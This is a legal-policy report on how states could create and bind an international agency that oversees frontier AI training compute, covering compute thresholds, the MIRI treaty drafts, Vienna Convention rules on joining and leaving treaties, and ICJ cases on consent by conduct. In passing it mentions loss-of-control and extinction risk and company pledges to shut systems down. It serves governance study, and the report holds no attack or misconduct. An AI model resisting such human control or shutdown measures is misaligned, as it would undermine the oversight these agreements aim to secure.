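# Legal Basis and Consent Requirements for an International Agency Overseeing Frontier AI Compute

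## The proposed agency and what it would need authority to do

Some researchers, and more recently some heads of government, have proposed an international agency to oversee the training of frontier models, the most powerful AI models. Under modest proposals, the agency would collect reports and check them. Under ambitious ones, its inspectors would enter data centres, and companies would need a licence before starting a large training run. No such agency exists. Most proposals borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded by states in 1957, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An AI agency's lawful powers would depend on what states had agreed to, and different powers would need quite different agreements.

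### Why the proposals start from computing power

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that processes enormous amounts of data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The total arithmetic this requires, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication), is the model's training compute. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2×10^21 FLOP and its later GPT-4 at about 2×10^25, ten thousand times more.

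Arithmetic on that scale needs hardware that is hard to hide. Many proposals measure hardware against the H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia that performs up to 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, those sixteen chips would need about forty years to match GPT-4's total, so a developer who wants to finish in months needs thousands of chips and enough power and cooling to run them. The chips also come from very few firms. Belfield compares them with the goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which states coordinate nuclear exports. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) repeats Girish Sastry and others' description of compute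 as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that inspectors can find it, suppliers can refuse to sell it, and regulators can measure it.

Belfield points out that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. A rule that applies before a training run starts must therefore depend on something the developer knows beforehand, and FLOP is the obvious candidate. The European Union's AI Act already treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as carrying systemic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

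FLOP is still only an imperfect proxy for danger. More compute has tended to bring more capability, but this is not guaranteed, and better algorithms make any fixed limit less effective. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, what takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years. Belfield concedes that the institutions he proposes would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread a run across distant sites. Without the authority to lower its threshold, the agency would soon be checking the wrong runs, so that authority matters nearly as much as the threshold itself.

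### What a treaty can create

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. The states that have agreed to be bound are its parties, and as a rule it creates no duties for other states, called non-parties. An international organisation is a body that states set up, nearly always by treaty, with a legal existence separate from theirs. It can sign agreements, hold a budget and employ staff who answer to it instead of to their home governments. The treaty that creates it, called its constituent treaty, sets out its purposes, organs and powers. The organisation has only the powers its members gave it, though there is some argument about what those powers imply.

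There is no world legislature that could create an AI agency. The UN General Assembly can make recommendations, set up panels and adopt the text of a treaty, but each state decides for itself whether to join the treaty. The UN Security Council can bind every UN member when it finds a threat to peace, but the United States and China, the two states whose data centres matter most, each hold a veto there.

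The founding treaty need not set out all of the agency's powers and procedures. States created the IAEA first. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, then gave it the task of verifying that states without nuclear weapons keep their promises, and separate agreements between the IAEA and each country set out the details of inspection. States could build up an AI agency in similar stages, or try to settle everything in a single treaty.

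### Declaring, inspecting, licensing, stopping

The proposals combine four functions, and a state could accept some of them while refusing the rest.

Receiving declarations requires the least authority. A declaration might list the AI chips on a state's territory, where they are, and which large runs its companies plan. The agency needs little more than a mandate to ask for this information, keep it and protect it. Most of the burden falls on the state, which has to promise to report and then pass a law that makes companies tell it what they have. States can share such information without a treaty. But an agency with no other power cannot tell whether a declaration leaves out a data centre.

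Agency inspectors would work on a state's territory, where foreign officials may not exercise public functions without that state's consent. The state can give consent in the constituent treaty, in a side agreement or visit by visit. Inspectors need legal immunity for their official acts, and the owner of the building, usually a private company, must be legally required to admit them. Training code and weights are valuable to rivals, so the right of access must come with confidentiality rules. The agency's access also depends on which sites the consent covers. Routine inspections cover sites the state has declared, but a challenge inspection, which one party requests at short notice because it suspects another of a breach, may extend to undeclared ones.

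States have been far less willing to let international bodies decide whether an activity may go ahead than to let them inspect it. For the agency's licences to have effect, parties would have to prohibit every unlicensed run above a threshold and accept the agency's decisions as binding within their territory, which is where the sovereignty objection is strongest. The treaty would also need to set grounds for refusal and limit delay, since the agency could otherwise block a run by never answering. A milder design would leave licensing to national regulators and have the agency certify that their systems meet a common standard.

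An order to stop a training run is like a refused licence, except that the company has already spent much of the money, the government may have supported the project, and a slow response could defeat the order's purpose. For these orders, the agency needs the power to bind a state party without its separate consent. Because the agency has no police, the state must have a duty to shut down the machines before it disputes the order.

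### The proposals in outline

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes building an international system up from national rules. Companies would notify their own government before a frontier training run, and governments might later require risk assessments and then advance approval. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems while also promoting research and wider sharing of benefits, a dual role modelled on the IAEA's. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, with trial audits and inspections of data centres as the last step. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would put pressure on states by barring those without a certified system from importing the most advanced chips. National governments would keep the power to approve or halt a run, so the agency would need comparatively little legal authority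 of its own. Belfield expects the system to take years or decades to build.

Scholefield and her co-authors, two of whom work at the Existential Risk Observatory, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and then wrote their own, a "conditional" treaty. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable, a power that Belfield's proposal lacks. A network of national institutes is not automatically an international organisation, so drafters would have to settle whether a company in California, for example, would be obeying the network or the American institute acting on the network's advice. The thresholds they found in proposals for international agreements vary ten-thousandfold,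 from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

The most complete drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Its researchers hold that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction, so the institute wants to halt development and supervise whatever is still allowed. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September 2025 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters acknowledge that they are "not well-versed in international law". A second draft, by Scher and colleagues, followed in November 2025. Both would have parties ban the largest training runs and supervise a middle band, but they give control to different states.

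| | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Body | International Superintelligence Agency | A "coalition" of all parties, with a Coalition Technical Body |
| Assembly of all parties | Yes, one vote each | None |
| Executive council | 15 seats: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, with room for more members |
| How the council decides | Mostly by majority | By consensus, with a veto for each member over the technical body |
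| Runs above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Ban |
| Runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report; the agency can refuse | Advance report; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Chip clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared facilities open to inspection | Only in monitored facilities |
| Budget | Contributions from all parties | Contributions from council members |

The September draft contains all four functions and follows the pattern of existing organisations, with a conference, a council and a secretariat under a Director-General. Parties would register their large chip clusters within 120 days and renew the register at least every 90 days. They would accept continuous verification at those sites and challenge inspections elsewhere, and would report medium-sized runs for approval. The agency could order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities,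 and any chips whose use it could not verify would have to be powered off. Because AI has no existing counterpart to the IAEA, the same text has to create the agency and impose the duties.

Scher and colleagues keep most of the duties but put a council of the United States and China in charge. They reason that these two countries lead in AI, that no agreement works without both, and that a small council can amend the rules quickly. Other parties, such as France or India, would owe the same duties as the council members, and their companies would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors, yet they would have no vote on the rules. A state might well accept those terms to keep its access to chips, but it would be consenting to something quite different from membership of an ordinary international organisation.

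The ban would cover new runs smaller than those behind models already publicly available in 2025. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10^24. The drafters think illegal runs on undeclared chips would be infeasibly slow, because sixteen H100s perform about 1.6×10^16 operations a second at full speed and would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But the same chips would reach 10^22 in about a week, so a run in the supervised band could take place on hardware that nobody has to declare. The agency would have to rely on the state to find and report it.

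Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. They proposed working toward the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building.

### Where negotiations stand in December 2026

The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, which writes reports, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is a forum for governments. Neither can bind a state. In September 2026, according to Infobae's *Más de 20 países piden ante la ONU crear una institución internacional* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres drew attention to a panel report on the safety of advanced systems and the loss of human control, and supported examining a new international body.

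The President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September together with Norway's prime minister and 20 other leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, bringing the total above 30. The call asks UN member states to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Verification might one day involve inspectors, but the call does not mention licences or stop orders, and it is not binding. Press accounts tend to describe it in stronger terms, as a demand for an agency. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), summarising a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, describes the leaders as endorsing the creation of one.

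Work since then has concentrated on the lightest of the four functions. When the signatories met online in late October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, modelled on how aviation studies near misses, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. On 13 October, about 400 scientists had asked for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. In the "Paris call" of November, signed by ten companies and six governments, the companies promise to shut systems down when things go wrong, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce this.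 Britain took part in the Paris meeting and plans to put AI at the forefront of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office named the goal as a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

The United States and China signed neither the September call nor the Paris one. The US domestic approach rests on a White House accord in which six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, accepted voluntary measures. Washington and Beijing did agree in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel was not yet working by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

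Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to China's state news agency, Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). China also promotes a World AI Cooperation Organization and objects to closed groupings. Its foreign ministry repeated that objection days before the summit, when the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains.

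Trump went a step further on 20 November and announced "joint guardrails, the two of us". This was a notable turn, as he had long argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. A two-power arrangement is closer in form to MIRI's November draft than to anything the 30-odd leaders have in mind. Its content could not yet be compared, because neither the terms of the guardrails nor a date for negotiating them had been announced, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

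## How a state agrees to a treaty, and how it leaves

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains most of the rules on joining and leaving treaties. It came into force in 1980 and covers treaties that create international organisations, so it would apply to the founding text of an AI agency. China is a party. The United States signed it in 1970 and never ratified it, but the US government regards many of its rules as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law.

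### From signature to entry into force

A state normally becomes a party to a treaty by express consent, meaning a formal act. Article 11 of the Vienna Convention lists signature, an exchange of documents, ratification, acceptance, approval and accession, and adds "any other means if so agreed". For important treaties, the usual act is ratification. Diplomats sign the text, the government obtains whatever approval its national law requires, and it then deposits a document stating that the state agrees to be bound. Even if its parliament has voted for the treaty, the state is not a party until the government deposits this document. A state that missed the signing can usually join later by accession, which has the same effect. Article 11 also lets governments agree on less formal means, though lawyers disagree about how far conduct alone can replace a formal act.

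Signature alone can bind a state if the treaty provides for it. Two governments that want a quick agreement might choose this, and the United States and China could use it for the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced after meeting Xi if both wanted them to be binding. It would hardly work for an agency with inspectors, because most governments would have to change their own laws before they could admit inspectors.

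A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it owes very little. Article 18 requires it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose", until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that had signed a compute treaty would not have to declare its chips or open its data centres. Its companies could probably go on training models above the planned limit, since one more large run would not make the treaty pointless. A crash programme to build the system the treaty aims to prevent, timed to finish before the rules took effect, would be a much clearer breach, but there is little case law on which acts breach the duty. A state can easily end the duty, as the United States did in 2002 when it wrote to the UN that it did not intend to become a party to the statute of the International Criminal Court, which it had signed sixteen months earlier.

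Under Article 24, a treaty enters into force as its text provides. If it has no such provision, every negotiating state must first agree to be bound. Drafters therefore have to choose how many ratifications to require, and their choices have varied widely. In July 2026, 29 states signed the agreement founding China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which needs only three ratifications to take effect. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, points out that if the organization had three members, its council would have a quorum of two. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, needs ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force. The IAEA's founders required eighteen ratifications, including at least three from a list of five countries. A compute agency without the United States or China would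 have little to inspect, so drafters would be tempted to require ratification by both, but then either could keep the treaty from taking effect.

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states may apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it. Syria declared in September 2013 that it would do so with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and international inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before the convention formally took effect for Syria. Provisional application would suit AI, where a two-year wait can span several generations of models. But a state can end it by telling the others that it does not intend to become a party, with no notice period unless they have agreed on one.

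A state may also try to join with a reservation, a statement made on signing or joining that excludes or changes the effect of some clause for that state. Article 19 permits reservations unless the treaty prohibits them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. If the treaty creates an organisation, Article 20 normally requires the organisation itself to accept them. A reservation for military data centres would let a state exempt any training run by carrying it out in one. Drafters would do better to prohibit reservations, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its main articles.

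### The first AI treaty has one party

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. It was the first binding treaty on AI, and the EU, the United States and Britain all signed that day. By October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories, including Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, which the EU deposited on 15 May 2026.

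Article 30 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires five ratifications, including at least three from the Council's member states. The EU is not a member state, so all three member-state ratifications are still missing. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification. If the fifth came in December 2026, for example, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. China, which took no part in the drafting, could join only after entry into force, and only if every existing party agreed to invite it.

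The EU took twenty months to go from signature to ratification, even though its AI Act already contained much of what the convention requires. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article based on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests why others are slower. Some of the delay is ordinary legislative work. But entry into force would also set up a Conference of the Parties to interpret the convention and follow how members carry it out, and governments may be wary of anything that could narrow their freedom to regulate while competitors keep theirs. If this guess about motives is right, the prospects for a compute agency are poor, because governments are wary even of a conference that can only make recommendations, has no inspectors, and mainly requires the parties to send in reports.

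The governments are hesitating even though the convention's terms are already loose. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private activity, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. Norway chose to apply the principles, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. A party can amend its declaration at any time.

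Under Article 3, parties also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, as long as these respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", except where testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier training run is nearly always research on a system that is not yet available, so the convention leaves out almost everything a compute agency would oversee.

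According to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), which draws on interviews about the negotiations, the treaty was kept loose so that more countries would join. American negotiators had no federal AI law to guide them and did not want to get ahead of Congress, so they pushed for a treaty that covered only government uses of AI. Canada, Japan and Britain also wanted flexibility on companies. Germany, France and several other EU members accepted this because the AI Act would bind companies in Europe anyway, and they preferred a weaker treaty that many countries would join to a stronger one that few would. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had always held that the treaty should cover private actors. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warned that the lack of clarity could undermine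 the convention's aim, given how much of AI is in private hands. Two years on, countries have signed the convention, but hardly any have ratified it.

A compute agency could not make the same bargain. Private companies own most of the data centres it would inspect, and a party that could choose its own "appropriate measures" for them could choose to keep the inspectors out.

### Ways out

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state can leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 gives a state no right to leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then the state must give twelve months' notice. Neither the UN Charter nor the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) has an exit clause. When the United States joined the WHO in 1948, it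 reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, and it gave that notice in January 2025.

A state that cannot use an exit clause might argue that circumstances have changed. Article 62 allows this argument only if the change was unforeseen, the old circumstances were an essential basis of the state's consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that the most likely such change for AI would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking those inside. It is doubtful that this argument would succeed, because researchers, including Finke, already write about outsiders catching up, so the parties could hardly call it unforeseen. The International Court of Justice applied this condition strictly in 1997, when Hungary tried to escape a treaty on building dams on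 the Danube. Hungary relied partly on advances in environmental knowledge, which the court found were not completely unforeseen. A government arguing that AI had advanced faster than expected would probably get the same answer.

Arms control treaties usually include an exit clause. Under Article X of the NPT, a party may withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, and state what the events are.

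North Korea is the only state that has used the withdrawal clause. It gave notice in March 1993, after the IAEA had asked to inspect two undeclared sites, and suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before the three months ran out. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, citing American hostility and an IAEA resolution, and claimed that it needed to give only the one remaining day of notice. Other states disputed that a government could pause its notice for almost ten years and then resume it. Finke reports that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate and that the United States considers North Korea to be in violation of the treaty. The dispute has had little practical effect, because nobody could enforce North Korea's duty to accept inspectors even if the withdrawal was invalid. North Korea had expelled the inspectors at the end of December 2002, before the announcement,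 and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Exit clauses differ in what a state has to show and how long it has to wait.

| Treaty | Ground for leaving | Notice | States that have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Extraordinary events | 3 months | North Korea (disputed) |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Extraordinary events | 3 months | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Extraordinary events | 6 months | United States, 2002 |
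| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Extraordinary events | 12 months, or longer during a war | None |
| Paris Agreement on climate | None needed | 1 year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
| European anti-torture convention | None needed | 12 months | Russia, 2026 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | None needed | 3 months | Not yet in force |

Of these, the anti-torture convention most resembles an AI agency in one respect, because it sends a committee of independent experts into prisons. Russia gave notice of withdrawal on 30 October 2025, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Россия официально ушла из Европейской конвенции по предупреждению пыток*, which blames the Council of Europe for blocking the election of a Russian member to the committee. The committee's mandate in Russia ended when the withdrawal took effect on 1 November 2026. But Russian authorities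 had already refused to cooperate, as UA.News' *Russia withdrew from the Council of Europe Convention against Torture* reported. A notice period extends a state's legal duty for a year or so, but it cannot by itself make the state admit inspectors. A state can also stop cooperating without leaving. In 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without Russia having withdrawn.

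### How much notice an AI agreement needs

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, recommends that an agreement capping training compute require four months' notice of withdrawal and allow withdrawal only for extraordinary events. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, while some countries well behind them have not, and that one of these outsiders obtains enough chips for a run at the cap and starts building a data centre to house them. The signatories want to be able to leave and resume larger runs before the outsider catches up, so the notice period should be no longer than its building time. Finke takes the cap to be roughly what a single American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes twelve months, but the fastest completed frontier facility took only about four.

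Four months' notice would be short for a treaty, but not exceptionally so. Of the 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010, about 28% have notice periods of four months or less. The Chinese-led organisation's agreement requires at least a year's notice.

Finke's reasoning depends heavily on how high the cap is. Under the cap of 10^24 FLOP in the two MIRI drafts, about a hundred H100s running at full speed would reach the limit in four months. Those chips would cost about $3 million, and an outsider could install them in an existing building, so the time it takes to build a gigawatt-scale centre would be irrelevant. Finke accepts that the period would have to change if the smallest restricted data centre became easier to build. He also assumes that signatories cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in compute. That might change with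 large-scale monitoring, and good enough monitoring would make a longer period safe.

A four-month notice period favours the state that leaves, so the remaining parties might want a longer one. If the United States gave notice, its data centres would already be built, and it could begin a forbidden run on the day the period ended. The agency would lose its right to inspect American sites that same day. The other parties would have four months to persuade the United States to stay or to prepare runs of their own.

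Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, citing the disputes over exits from the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. His agreement would in any case have a fixed term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not then agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. He thinks governments will want a plausible way out because their view of AI's risks may change quickly, and that a treaty that leaves them too little freedom is more likely to be broken.

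### Does joining surrender sovereignty?

Some opponents think that no exit clause would make such an agency acceptable. At the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, reported. The newsletter behind The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* has since made the case at more length. Its target is a letter in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an "international effort" to pace AI development, which the newsletter takes to mean rule by a supranational committee. Put step by step, the objection is:

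1. A sovereign state has the final say over what companies may do on its territory.
2. If an agency licensed training runs, it would have the final say over some of them.
3. Voters could neither remove the agency's officials nor repeal its rules.
4. The state would get nothing dependable in return, because nobody could check that its rivals were complying.
5. So a state that joined would be giving away part of its sovereignty for very little.

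Whether the agency would have the final say depends on its powers. If it only collected declarations, or certified national regulators as Belfield proposes, each government would still decide which training runs could go ahead. The objection applies fully to the September 2025 MIRI draft, whose agency could refuse a run, and even more strongly to the November draft, which leaves that decision to the United States and China.

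Voters have some control over an international agency. They cannot dismiss its inspectors, but they can elect a government that gives notice of withdrawal from the treaty. The United States has now left the Paris Agreement twice after a change of president. However, a state that withdraws to escape one bad rule must leave the whole treaty.

The Dossier mainly argues that no inspectors could verify what companies do in China, so an agreement would slow down only the United States. But an agency with inspectors could operate only if China had agreed to admit them, and China has let international inspectors into its chemical plants for decades. If China refused, the United States would have no reason to join. The critics have a stronger case when they doubt that inspectors could check AI training as reliably as they check chemicals, and legal arguments can't settle that question.

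International lawyers usually answer the charge that joining a treaty surrenders sovereignty with the *Wimbledon* case. In March 1921 Germany refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship, carry 4,200 tons of munitions through the Kiel Canal to the Polish naval base at Danzig. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. Germany argued that passage would violate its neutrality in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia, and that a state could not sign away so basic a sovereign right. In August 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled against Germany. The judges agreed that a treaty obligation restricts how a state may use its sovereign rights. But they held that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty",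 so a state exercises its sovereignty when it accepts such a restriction. They added that courts should read an unclear clause of this kind narrowly, though never against its plain terms. A vaguely worded right of inspection would therefore probably give an AI agency less power than its drafters hoped.

The ruling is a good answer to the claim that a state loses its sovereignty merely by making a promise. It is less helpful on promises as open-ended as accepting a licensing power. Germany had promised specifically to keep one canal open, while a state that joined a licensing agency would be agreeing to future decisions about technology that did not yet exist. States can give that kind of advance consent, and some have, but the vaguer the power, the harder it is to tell what they agreed to when they signed.

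The judges also did not ask how freely Germany had consented, though it had signed at Versailles under the threat of renewed war. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention now makes a treaty void if a state was forced into it by an unlawful threat or use of force. Many developing countries tried to have the article cover economic pressure as well, but failed. A country that joined a compute treaty because it could not otherwise buy advanced chips, as under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, would therefore be bound even if it felt it had little choice.

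A state's sovereign right to make treaties includes the right to refuse them, so a government that thinks an AI agency is a bad bargain can stay out. Kratsios objected to international bodies, which leaves room for a deal with Beijing. If Trump's guardrails with Xi became a treaty, they would bind the United States within their scope as firmly as any agency's rules, without giving power to a new body.

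## Can consent be inferred from taking part?

Governments often cooperate with an international body long before they ratify its treaty, and some never ratify. They attend its meetings, fill in its forms and occasionally admit visiting teams. If such cooperation could bind them, an AI agency would not have to wait for parliaments to ratify its treaty, which can be slow. The Council of Europe's AI convention had only one ratification after two years. But international law rarely allows consent to be inferred from conduct. Courts have been especially reluctant to infer it when a treaty specifies how states join and a state has not followed that procedure, which would usually be the situation for an AI agency.

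Inferred consent is agreement that others read from a state's conduct or silence, without any formal act. It is easy to confuse with advance consent, in which a state joining a treaty formally agrees to a procedure that will later produce obligations it cannot yet list. For example, Article IX of the Genocide Convention lets either side in a dispute about the convention go to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), so a state that joins agrees to answer there for events that have not happened yet. When Rwanda joined in 1975, it attached a reservation declaring that it was not bound by Article IX.

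Suppose an AI treaty let the agency's council lower a compute threshold by vote. Each party would have to respect the new threshold because it had ratified a treaty that allowed such votes, so nobody would need to infer consent from its behaviour. The same is true of tacit acceptance, where a change binds every party that does not object in time, because each party agreed on joining that its silence would count as acceptance. The agency would be relying on inferred consent if it claimed that a non-party had to keep its training runs below the threshold because it had quietly done so for some years.

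Two doctrines, acquiescence and estoppel, can give conduct this kind of effect. Under acquiescence, a state's silence counts as agreement if it knew or ought to have known of another state's claim and the claim called for a protest. Estoppel prevents a state from going back on a clear and consistent position if another state has relied on that position and would be harmed by the change. For example, if a government wrote every year that it would keep its training runs below a cap, and a rival dismantled a data centre because of those letters, the rival could argue estoppel without having to prove that the government had ever meant what it wrote.

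### West Germany and the convention it did not ratify

The 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf dealt with rights over the seabed off a state's coast. Under Article 6, neighbours who could not agree on a boundary had to use an equidistance line, which is equally far from both coasts at every point, unless special circumstances justified another line. West Germany's North Sea coast curves inward between those of Denmark and the Netherlands, so two equidistance lines would have met in front of it and left West Germany a small share of the seabed. Denmark and the Netherlands, which had ratified the convention, argued that West Germany, which had only signed it, had accepted Article 6 by its conduct.

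They had a fair amount of evidence. West Germany had not formally objected to Article 6 at the conference and had signed the convention without a reservation to that article. It had once announced that it intended to ratify. It had cited the convention in support of its own claims to the seabed, and in August 1964 its negotiators had agreed a joint minute with the Dutch that referred to Article 6.

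The ICJ (1969) rejected the argument that West Germany's conduct had bound it to the convention. Only "a very definite, very consistent course of conduct" could have supported that argument, and the judges could not see why West Germany had not ratified the convention if it wanted to accept it. When states have agreed on a procedure for joining, a court should not lightly presume that a state which could have used the procedure but did not has become bound in some other way. The judges also reasoned that if West Germany had claimed rights under the convention because of its friendly declarations, the other states would have told it to ratify first. They noted that the convention allowed reservations to Article 6, so Denmark and the Netherlands were trying to hold West Germany to a rule that it could have opted out of even as a party.

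The Court held that West Germany's conduct could bind it to the rules only through estoppel. Denmark or the Netherlands would have had to show that West Germany had clearly and consistently accepted the rules, and that they had relied on this to their detriment. The judges found no evidence of that. West Germany had also reserved its position as soon as its neighbours began to draw boundaries. Its earlier statements might suggest that it had accepted the general idea of a coastal state's rights, but the judges did not treat them as accepting the rules for drawing boundaries. Similarly, a government could copy an AI treaty's definition of a training run into its own law without accepting the treaty's cap.

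### Thailand and the map

In 1904 Siam (now Thailand) made a treaty with France, which ruled Cambodia as a protectorate. The treaty set the border between Siam and Cambodia along a watershed in the Dangrek mountains and left the exact line to a joint commission. At Siam's request, French officers drew the maps. The commission had stopped working by the time the maps arrived in 1908, so it never approved them. One map put the clifftop temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia. Thailand later argued that the true watershed followed the cliff edge and left the temple in Thailand.

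In the *Case Concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962), the ICJ accepted that the map had no binding force when it was made. But the Siamese government received fifty sets of the maps and did not object. The interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked the French and asked for fifteen more copies of each map for provincial governors. In 1930 the prince, no longer interior minister, visited the temple on an archaeological tour, and a French official received him there under the French flag. The prince later sent photographs with a message that seemed to treat France as the host.

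A Thai survey in 1934–35 found that the map did not follow the watershed, but Thailand did not raise this when it negotiated a new treaty with France in 1937. In 1947, a commission met in Washington to hear Thailand's complaints about the frontier. Thailand complained about several stretches but not the one at Preah Vihear, and it filed a map that showed the temple in Cambodia. France sent four notes about Thai keepers at the temple between February 1949 and July 1950, and received no reply. Thailand first disputed the map in 1958.

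By nine votes to three, the Court held that the temple was in Cambodia. The judges reasoned that if Siam disagreed with the maps, it should have reacted within a reasonable time after receiving them, so its silence, together with the prince's thanks, amounted to acceptance. Even if this was doubtful, Thailand could no longer deny having accepted the maps, because it had enjoyed a stable frontier under the 1904 treaty for fifty years, and France and Cambodia had relied on its acceptance. Thailand argued that only minor officials had seen the maps, but the foreign minister had seen them too. The judges added that a government that shows such documents only to minor officials does so at its own risk. Local Thai officials had carried out some administration in the area, but this did not help Thailand because the central government's attitude had been consistent.

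Siam's position differed from West Germany's mainly because Siam was already a party to the treaty. Siam's conduct helped to settle the location of a frontier it had already agreed to, whereas Denmark and the Netherlands argued that West Germany's conduct bound it to a treaty it had not joined. The 1904 treaty also set no procedure for accepting a map, so Siam had not skipped a formal step. Siam could have answered the specific claim on the map with a letter, but did not. West Germany did object when it faced specific claims.

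The judges also gave weight to the need for stable borders. That would be a poor argument for keeping an AI compute threshold fixed, since the threshold has to change as algorithms improve. The case is still a warning to states that do ratify an AI treaty. If the treaty let inspectors examine "records", and they openly copied training logs for ten years without objection from the host, the host would find it hard to argue later that logs were not records.

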